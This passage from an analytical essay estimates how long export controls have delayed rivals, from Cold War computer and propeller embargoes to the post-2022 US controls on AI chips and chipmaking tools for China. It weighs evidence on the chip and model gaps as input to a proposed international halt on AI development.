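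Lack of interest cannot explain all of the three-quarters. Some of those governments gave up because an ally promised protection, some because they feared sanctions, and some perhaps because controls had made the project look too hard. Sweden had no alliance treaty to lose, so its decision is better evidence of free choice than Japan's or West Germany's. Cabinets decided in secret, and no dataset records how much each reason mattered to them. The share due to controls could be close to zero or more than half, depending on how many of the fourteen would have gone ahead without them.

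The states that persisted are different, and they matter most for a ban. The three programmes that succeeded after starting in the 1970s or later took roughly ten years longer on average than the early ones. Nobody bombed any of the three, so force explains none of the extra time. If secrecy delayed them by the two or three years that Union Carbide's analysts estimated for countries with some industry, it explains up to a third of the extra time. Some mixture of export controls, poverty, poor management and leaders who were in no hurry explains the remaining seven years or so, but the evidence cannot separate these causes. South Africa took only five years, so the extra time was not inevitable.

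Iran's is the only long programme that outsiders repeatedly sabotaged and bombed. By the highest official estimates, Stuxnet delayed it by two years and the June 2025 attacks by another two, which together account for about four of the 41 years since 1985. When Iran suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure in 2003, the suspension lasted at least as long as the delay either attack is estimated to have caused.

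## How long did controls on other technologies delay their targets?

Governments have tried to deny their rivals many technologies besides nuclear weapons, from cotton-spinning machines to stealth aircraft. The broadest attempt was the Western embargo against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

### The embargo on Soviet computers

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. It ran for 45 years, and computing was one of its main targets, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. In the mid-1980s its 15 members were Japan and most of NATO.

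No treaty bound CoCom's members. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes a gentlemen's agreement in which members chose the embargoed goods unanimously, kept the lists secret and left enforcement to each country's own customs and police. Nobody could punish a government that ignored a decision. In the 1970s French exporters sold metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom, which then refused an American company permission to sell comparable ones. The members also had unequal stakes, as trade with the Communist bloc made up 1.7 per cent of American exports but 2 to 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries.

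Soviet computing began close behind the West. MESM, the first Soviet computer to store its program in memory, went into regular use in December 1951, two and a half years after Cambridge University's EDSAC. The gap then widened. In the late 1970s, when the American government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer, Time reported that the Soviets were three to ten years behind and not catching up. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology generally about five years behind, and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the fullest account, comparing the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

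| Period | Technology | Soviet lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1950s | First stored-program computer in regular use | 2.5 |
| Early 1970s | Mainframes (large office computers) copied from IBM's System/360 | 7 to 8 |
| Late 1970s | Mainframes copied from IBM's System/370 | 7 to 8 |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| 1984 | Microprocessors and minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| 1984 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |
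| 1984 | Supercomputers | At least 9 |

These figures cover the date a product was first delivered but not the quantity produced. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Its analysts added about four years to the mainframe lag when they took quantity, quality and price into account. Even a steady lag can mean a large difference in performance. American and Japanese firms were quadrupling the capacity of memory chips about every three years, so a four-year lag meant Soviet chips held about a sixth as much.

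### Copying and its limits

Soviet leaders were late to adopt computing partly by choice. According to Goodman, who studied Soviet computing at the University of Virginia, they began to reassess its value only in the late 1950s and took about twelve years to adopt the view held in other developed countries. They then relied heavily on foreign technology. The Soviet Union and its allies modelled their Ryad mainframes on IBM's, which saved development costs and let them run most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

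Soviet engineers could not start copying an American design until it existed, and they then had to adapt it to their own factories. On some early processors, they spread the work over several chips because they could not reliably make a single chip that did it all. The second generation of Ryad computers was at least as far behind IBM as the first. Copying therefore kept the Soviet Union from falling much further behind, but did not let it catch up.

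Buying a whole factory did not solve the problem either. A Japanese firm built a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which suits military equipment because it resists radiation. The firm handed the plant over in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of capacity. The CIA reported that the Japanese equipment worked and blamed poor Soviet metals.

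The agency's summary lists nine reasons for the lag in computers, and the embargo is not among them. The reasons include central planning, secrecy between Soviet institutes, production quotas, weak incentives for managers and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. The analysts did expect further progress to depend on Western hardware and software, whether obtained legally or stolen. But they judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military projects. Civilian industry and the Eastern European allies bore the shortages, although the embargo was meant to hold back the military.

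CoCom lifted its restrictions on any particular computer technology after about five years on average, according to McCarthy's *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988). Lotysz's *Circumventing restrictions* attributes one loosening of the rules to competition between Western manufacturers. A Soviet buyer who wanted a machine as soon as it went on sale had to wait about five years, or less if someone smuggled one in. The embargo probably delayed Soviet efforts to make such machines by less, because weaknesses in the Soviet system would have slowed production anyway. A range of zero to five years seems fair, but no more precise figure is possible. A National Academies panel that reviewed intelligence on Soviet acquisitions in the 1980s concluded that it could not yet assess even the recent changes in the controls.

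### Quieter submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and Soviet nuclear submarines were loud for two decades. Owen Cote's history of the subject, published by the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that the Soviet navy probably did not adopt the American quieting methods of the early 1960s until its Victor III class, first deployed in 1978, a lag of about 17 years. Yet the American official responsible for explaining the programme had said that the technology involved no secrets and that progress came from many small engineering steps.

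Much of the lag came from Soviet priorities. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Soviet navy emphasised speed for 20 years and turned to quieting only in about 1975. The Victor III came three years later.

Curved propeller blades make less noise, but shaping large ones accurately takes machine tools that can move in many directions at once, and CoCom banned selling these to the Soviet bloc. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the best-known breach. In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation bought four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state firm, supplied the computers to control them. Both companies misdescribed the goods to their own governments. Two machines were in place by December 1983, and four smaller ones followed in 1984. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing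 until 1985.

Wrubel reports a Pentagon official's estimate that Toshiba's sale advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion to counteract. Other claims about the cost ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and King's College London considers the true figure hard to determine. Japan disputed the American view of the damage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had comparable French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Neither Toshiba nor the Pentagon was a neutral judge, because Toshiba faced calls for a ban on its products in America and the Pentagon wanted stricter controls.

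The Victor III was at sea five years before the first Toshiba machine was in place, so the machines cannot have made it quieter. At most, they made the propellers quieter on the next class, the Akula, which by the mid-1980s was nearly as quiet as many American submarines.

The Pentagon's seven to ten years is also an estimate of how much longer the ban would have delayed Soviet propellers if everyone had obeyed it. In practice, the ban seems to have delayed Soviet buyers by only about a year once they started looking, since they made their first approach in early 1980 and had contracts in 1981. The ban would have worked much better if two companies had not broken it. They were paid $17.4 million for the main machines, a tiny fraction of any of the damage estimates.

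### Missiles: stopped, slowed and undeterred

Seven rich democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, and it now has 35 members. Like CoCom, it is an informal agreement. Its members promise to almost never export rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, or the factories to make them. Since 1990, American law has also imposed sanctions on foreign companies that trade in such goods.

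The cancellation of Argentina's Condor II missile is the regime's clearest success. Argentina developed the missile, which would have had a range of about 1,000 kilometres, in the 1980s with European suppliers and with money and support from Egypt and Iraq. The partnership fell apart under American pressure, President Menem cancelled the project in 1991, and Argentina joined the MTCR two years later. Argentina has not built such a missile in the 35 years since the cancellation. Export controls removed the suppliers, but Menem also wanted good relations with Washington, so his and his successors' choices explain the absence of a missile at least as much as the controls do. South Africa followed a similar path, giving up its large rocket by 1993 and joining in 1995.

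South Korea, an American ally, accepted limits on the range of its missiles for 42 years. In 1979, a year after it first tested a ballistic missile, it agreed to an American limit of 180 kilometres. The two governments raised the limit in steps and dropped it in 2021. For most of that time, South Korea had the industry to build longer-range missiles. It accepted the limit because it depended on American protection, which is also why it gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

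Controls slowed India mainly in its space programme. In 1991 it contracted with Russia for rocket engines that burn very cold liquid fuels, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions in 1992, and the next year Russia agreed to supply only finished engines. India first launched a satellite rocket with a Russian engine in 2001 and with one of its own in 2014. The 13-year gap is a rough upper estimate of the delay, because the work also suffered from a shortage of money and the arrest in 1994 of the engineer in charge, on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. The ban was meant to stop missiles, but India's military missiles use other kinds of engine, so the long delay mattered little to them. The Agni missile first flew in 1989, and a version with a range of about 5,000 kilometres flew in 2012.

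North Korea kept developing missiles despite the MTCR. It was testing copies of the Soviet Scud by 1984, three years before the MTCR existed. It tested the longer-range Nodong in 1993 and an intercontinental missile in 2017, 60 years after the Soviet Union's first. It also became a supplier. Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri, both first tested in 1998, derive from the Nodong. As Khan's network had done with centrifuges, a single seller did much to undo the controls that dozens of governments had adopted.

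### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are harder to guess. For most of the 1990s, the United States generally let companies export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP for free, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000.

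For a foreign government or a careful user, the delay after 1991 was close to zero. Ordinary people waited longer, because popular American web browsers sold abroad had weak encryption keys until the late 1990s. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys, which left American users exposed too.

An earlier encryption secret did hold for a few years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency told nobody outside the intelligence world. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method independently in 1977. British secrecy therefore delayed public access to the method by at most four years, and the delay ended without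 spying or smuggling.

### Stealth aircraft and fighter engines

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become harder, with or without controls. Modern weapons contain so many interacting parts that a country copying them needs its own long experience designing, making and testing them. Much of the knowledge required is tacit, meaning engineers learn it by doing the work and cannot write it all down.

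In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany had similar battleships in service three years later because its shipyards already had most of the skills. China had much more help with stealth fighters than Germany had with battleships, including design data that American officials believe Chinese hackers stole. But its J-20 entered service only in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22 and 34 years after the first American stealth attack aircraft. Early J-20s reportedly used Russian engines.

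Fighter engines are good evidence for the argument. China began developing its WS-10 engine in the 1980s and had it in regular service only around 2010, about 35 years after the comparable American engine. Western governments had embargoed arms sales to China since 1989, but Russia sold it hundreds of fighter engines during this period, which Chinese engineers could take apart. Having the engines did not teach them how to make their own, much as Soviet engineers in Yerevan had a Japanese factory but could not fill it.

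Controls may still have added to the delay, because tacit skill spreads through training, joint work and access to good tools, and a government can forbid all three. If China had been free to hire Western engine companies in 1990 as it hired Western carmakers, it might have learned sooner. Complexity and controls probably reinforce each other, and nobody has a good way to separate their effects. The 12-year lag may also be an underestimate, because the J-20's performance is secret and the aircraft may be worse than the F-22.

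### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons do not require rare materials or very large plants, and many of the chemicals involved have ordinary industrial uses. Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and nerve agent in 1984, but exporting countries did not form the Australia Group to restrict the relevant chemicals until 1985. The controls therefore did not delay Iraq's acquisition of chemical weapons, although they made later purchases more difficult. Ten years after the Australia Group formed, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve agent on the Tokyo subway.

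Most governments gave up chemical weapons anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban with inspections, came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, and in July 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered its declared stock, but UN-backed investigators blamed it for a nerve agent attack in 2017. As with nuclear weapons, restraint mostly reflected what governments wanted, and many armies had come to see chemical weapons as of little use against a protected enemy.

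### Britain's textile machines

Britain led the world in cotton-spinning in the late eighteenth century and tried to keep that lead by law. A 1719 act penalised people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and Parliament banned exports of textile machinery from 1774. Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on machinery exports in 1843.

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, England, in 1771. By 1784 a German merchant had a similar mill running near Düsseldorf. Several American investors tried copied machines from about 1786, with poor results. One of them, Moses Brown of Rhode Island, hired Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English mill and emigrated in 1789. Slater had a mill working by December 1790.

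America lagged Arkwright by 19 years, but most of that time passed before anyone there made a serious attempt. If serious attempts began in 1786, the British laws delayed them by at most four or five years. One trained worker then solved in about a year a problem that Americans had failed to solve with imported drawings and models. The ban on skilled workers emigrating, which Britain could hardly enforce, mattered more than the ban on exporting machines.

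### The cases side by side

| What was denied | By whom | To whom | Follower lag | Best estimate of counterfactual delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers and chips | CoCom | Soviet bloc | 3 to 10 years | 0 to 5 years |
| Machine tools for quiet propellers | CoCom | Soviet Union | About 17 years for quieting as a whole | About 1 year; perhaps 7 to 10 if nobody had broken the ban |
| Medium-range missile | MTCR and American pressure | Argentina | Never built | Indefinite, but partly choice |
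| Cold-fuel rocket engines | United States, through Russia | India | About 50 years | Up to 13 years |
| Long-range missiles | MTCR | North Korea | 60 years | Unknown |
| Strong encryption | United States | Foreign users | Months to a few years | Near zero for determined users, several years for ordinary ones |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | China | 34 years | Unknown; complexity explains much of the lag |
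| Fighter engines | Western governments | China | About 35 years | Unknown; complexity explains much of the lag |
| Chemical weapons | Australia Group | Iraq | About 45 years after Germany's first nerve agents | Zero, since controls came later |
| Textile machines and workers | Britain | Germany, United States | 13 to 19 years | At most 4 or 5 years for the United States |

Follower lags in the table range from months to 60 years, but the delays that can reasonably be attributed to controls are much shorter. For states that kept trying, the delay is usually under five years when it can be estimated. The main exception is India's engine, at up to 13 years. As a comparison of the last two columns shows, export controls don't account for all of North Korea's 60-year lag or China's 34-year lag.

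### What long and short delays share

A lack of tacit skill contributed to almost every long delay. It held up China's engines, India's rocket stage and Soviet chips, and it would have held up American cotton mills for longer if Slater had stayed in Derbyshire. Encryption is the opposite case because a complete working copy fits in a file, which the recipient can use without an apprenticeship.

A ban is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, because only those few have to agree to it and be watched. Russia was the only country willing to sell India the engine technology, so American pressure on one seller worked. The tools for submarine propellers also came from only a few companies, but one sale was enough to defeat the ban. Having few suppliers therefore helps only while all of them comply, and the same is true of the controls on AI chips since 2022.

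Large or visible facilities help governments notice a programme while there is still time to act. Programmes housed in chemical plants or software offices are harder to notice because the buildings look like thousands of others. Missile tests are hard to hide, so American officials could press Argentina and South Korea over specific projects. Visibility did not stop North Korea, though, because its government was prepared to bear the sanctions that followed.

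Civilian demand weakens controls because it leads companies to lobby against their own governments' rules. They did so when banks and shops needed strong encryption and when computer makers wanted customers in Eastern Europe. Stealth aircraft have no civilian buyers, so the American government never faced that pressure. The features that help controls last usually occur together, and ten cases are too few to show which matters most. Fighter engines do face civilian demand, since airliners use related engines, but they have all the other features, and China still took decades to develop them.

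### Famous cases are not a random sample

How long a control lasted often affects whether the case became famous, so these cases are a biased sample. The Toshiba sale became a scandal because a ban failed, and Slater is in American schoolbooks because he got past one. A ban that worked so well that nobody tried to break it would leave few documents and no scandal. Bans that failed within weeks and technologies that followers never wanted also leave little trace. Some of this bias makes controls look weaker than they were, and some makes them look stronger.

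The ten rows of the table contain fewer than ten independent tests, because the Soviet Union is the target in two of them and China in two others. Argentina's missile is a censored case, like the abandoned nuclear programmes, because nobody knows when it would have flown.

An average of the last column would therefore describe little beyond this list. A better sample would consist of items picked at random from an old control list, with the date each target country first made them. That sample would be hard to build, because CoCom kept its lists secret and most items on them were ordinary industrial goods, so historians have had little reason to find out when the Soviet Union first had them.

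## What have controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools delayed so far?

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the best AI chips and the machines for making them. This embargo is closer than any earlier one to the halt that MIRI proposes, because it restricts the same hardware. But it tries to keep one country behind a leader that is still advancing, whereas a halt would have to keep everyone below a fixed limit. Evaluators have measured the gap between American and Chinese models many times since the embargo began.

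### Who makes an AI chip, and what the rules cover

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and only Samsung and Intel come near the same standard. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes commercial EUV machines. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. They can print fairly fine circuits if the factory repeats the printing step several times, but the factory then makes fewer chips and more of them fail. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and Shanghai-based SMIC manufactures them.

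The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so that part of the embargo has been in place since about 2019. In 2022, American rules extended the embargo to Nvidia's best chips and a wide range of factory equipment. Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market. Washington banned one of these, the H800, in October 2023 and required a licence for its successor, the H20, in April 2025, but relented on the H20 that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Very few have arrived, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is partly because Chinese officials had begun to discourage companies from buying from Nvidia.

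### Factories and lithography machines: a lag of years

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometres, and a lower number means more transistors in the same area. SMIC's best process in late 2025, which used DUV machines, fell between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations. TSMC had reached 5 nanometres in 2020 and began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025.

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the silicon, only in 2026. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. ASML's customers had such machines in the mid-2000s, about twenty years earlier, but for most of that time Chinese factories could buy ASML's DUV machines and had little reason to want a domestic one.

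The delay to China's EUV lithography is harder to estimate. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* recounts earlier reporting that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government's target for chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. South Korean specialists consulted for Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

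The light source gives a rough check on these dates. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype that it says produces 15 watts, while a commercial machine needs about 500. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company expects to need another three to five years. ASML's supplier reached about 11 watts in 2012, and ASML had 250-watt sources in commercial machines in 2018 and 2019. At the same speed, Langdao would reach 250 watts in 2032 or 2033. It may go faster because it knows that the method works. But its 15 watts also seem to be measured before the mirrors absorb most of the light, which would overstate its progress. A finished source would still need mirrors and other parts that took ASML and its suppliers more than 20 years to perfect.

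| Technology | First use by the leaders | China | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14- to 16-nanometre manufacturing | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7-nanometre manufacturing | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years |
| 5-nanometre manufacturing | 2020 | Close to it in 2025 | Over 5 years |
| Own immersion DUV machines | Mid-2000s | 2026 | About 20 years |
| Own EUV machines making chips | 2019 | 2028 (official) or 2030 (insiders) | 9 to 11 years, perhaps far more |
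| AI chip as fast as Nvidia's H100 | 2022 | Early 2027, on Huawei's plans | 4 to 5 years |

The top row matters most for judging the 2022 rules, because SMIC was already four years behind TSMC three years before they took effect. That gap has since grown to a little over five years. If it would otherwise have stayed at four, the controls have so far delayed SMIC by one or two years. The delay may be longer, since SMIC might have been catching up, and it should grow every year that TSMC advances and SMIC has no EUV machine.

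Huawei hopes to get round the problem with a new way of arranging circuits. It aims to reach a transistor density comparable to that of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. TSMC plans to make 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, so the lag would be about three years if both companies keep to their plans. That would be a remarkable recovery, and I would not count on Huawei meeting its five-year target.

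### Chinese AI chips against Nvidia's

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, runs language models at an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of the H100's speed (Hart, 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*). At the low precision common in running models, it has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's later B300. Huawei plans to narrow the gap by releasing a new chip every year and connecting very large numbers of them. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, several months early. Huawei expects the 2028 and 2029 generations each to have roughly double the computing power of the one before.

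Huawei's larger weakness is quantity. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2025 output would have about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to about 4 per cent in 2026. Huawei says its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but it has published no sales figures to support this, and it cannot meet demand at home.

Some of the chips sold as Chinese were not fully made in China. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's statement in September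 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes". At the standard size of 384 chips each, these hold roughly 400,000 chips, all of which could have used TSMC's dies. Huawei's sales are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can produce.

### Models: a lag of months

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capability index, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months.

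In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models' cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best American models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025. That gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two American models made in April 2026.

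Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average and the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, the American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

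Other measurements also give longer lags than four months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months. The model scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics contest, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or not, and *How far behind are open models* argues that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would give a lag of about eight months, in line with CAISI's result.

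| Comparison | Evaluator | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, general ability, June 2026 | CAISI (2026) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber, July 2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
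| GLM-5.3, cyber, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Not everyone accepts that the lag is this large. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a translation of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The magazine had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's model. But most of the models built a site that worked perfectly, so the test can't show which model is most capable.

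### Why chips lag by years and models by months

Chinese developers have had far more computing power than Chinese factories could have supplied. They acquired some of it before the rules began in October 2022, when the investment fund behind DeepSeek bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. They obtained much of the rest legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which alarmed American investors in early 2025, on about 2,000 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules.

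China also obtained chips through smuggling. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there legally that year. An H20 does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were about as fast as the H100, smuggling supplied about as much arithmetic capacity as legal H20 sales. The H20's fast memory makes it more useful for running models than this comparison implies.

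Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Moonshot has been accused of training partly on restricted American chips in places such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Washington has tightened the rules on such rentals and that the lag may grow to as much as nine months.

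80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that, even with all these sources, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Chinese models are six and a half months behind. The delay is short because the leading developers are advancing quickly. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, and Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. Together, these rates increase the effective size of the leading runs 12- to 15-fold a year, so the leaders had a sixteenth of today's effective computing power only 12 or 13 months ago. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that also comes to about 13 months.

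The institute attributes the difference between 13 months and six and a half months to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's estimates of training runs are consistent with this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on the capability index. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took about 11 times as much and scored 150, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Six months of ordinary efficiency gains would account for a factor of less than two. The rest must come from distillation, skilled researchers, or training methods that use less computing than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines distillation and skilled researchers as ways for poorer companies to compete, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests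 that relying on distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks.

### How much of the model lag did the controls cause?

Chinese companies would have less computing power than American ones even without an embargo, because they spend less. Heffernan cites projections that the big American cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and the main Chinese ones $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5. If the difference in spending has nothing to do with the controls, the controls explain only the remaining factor of about two. By the institute's conversion, that factor equals a gap of three and a half months, or a little under two months after accounting for distillation. If Chinese firms spend less only because they cannot buy the chips they want, the controls explain the entire gap of six and a half months.

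After four years, the controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese models by between two and six and a half months. The range is rough because it compares one year's spending with a stock of chips that companies built up over several years. Distillation also hides some of the effect, because Chinese developers recover part of what the controls deny them by copying from American models. Without that copying, a Chinese developer would be about 13 months behind, according to the institute's figures.

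### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia and ASML, which lose sales to the controls, have both argued that an embargo leads China to learn to do without them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, ASML's finance chief said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would push China to build its own tools. The chip market gives the argument some support. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two Chinese firms to dominate chip sales for AI servers as Nvidia retreats, and Hart reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller designer, grew almost twentyfold in a year. Nvidia would probably have made these sales, and the money now pays for Chinese research.

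But China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014, so the controls did not cause the whole effort. A larger market has not removed the manufacturing bottleneck either. Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their best models, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but it plans to use them to run its models, not to train them.

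Both sides can be right, because one is asking when China will make its own tools and the other is asking how long its factories will go without them. Suppose that China would have built its own EUV machine in 2040 if it could have bought ASML's, but will build one in 2030 because of the embargo. The embargo would then have sped up self-sufficiency by ten years. It would also have kept Chinese factories without EUV for eleven years, from 2019, when ASML's customers began to use it in production, to 2030. The eleven-year delay matters more to someone who wants to slow Chinese AI in the 2020s, while the earlier self-sufficiency may matter more to someone who expects the rivalry to last until 2050.

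The controls also take time to cause a delay. AI chips work for several years, so companies that stocked up before a ban lose little until rivals move to newer chips in larger numbers. This is one reason to expect the lag to have been small in 2023 and to grow later, and Ahmed's nine-month figure would fit that pattern. The evidence so far is inconclusive, since the gap between Chinese and American models has moved between four and 14 months since 2023 without a clear trend. If Chinese EUV machines arrive around 2030, the controls may have their greatest effect in the few years before that.

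### Why a joint regime might do better

Nearly every source of computing power that Chinese developers have relied on exists because only one side enforces the embargo. China's police and customs have no reason to stop smuggled chips, and its government pays for factories to replace what the embargo denies. If Washington and Beijing enforced the controls together, Chinese inspectors would look for unregistered chips, and SMIC's chips, like TSMC's, would go to monitored sites. American enforcement has also been limited. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security pointed out that the bureau in charge had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

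Distillation would matter less, too, because a developer can use it to catch up with the frontier but not to go far past it. A shortage of computing power would also cause a longer delay if the leaders had stopped. If training runs stopped growing and only efficiency improved, at threefold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power would need about two and a half years to make up the difference, rather than 13 months.

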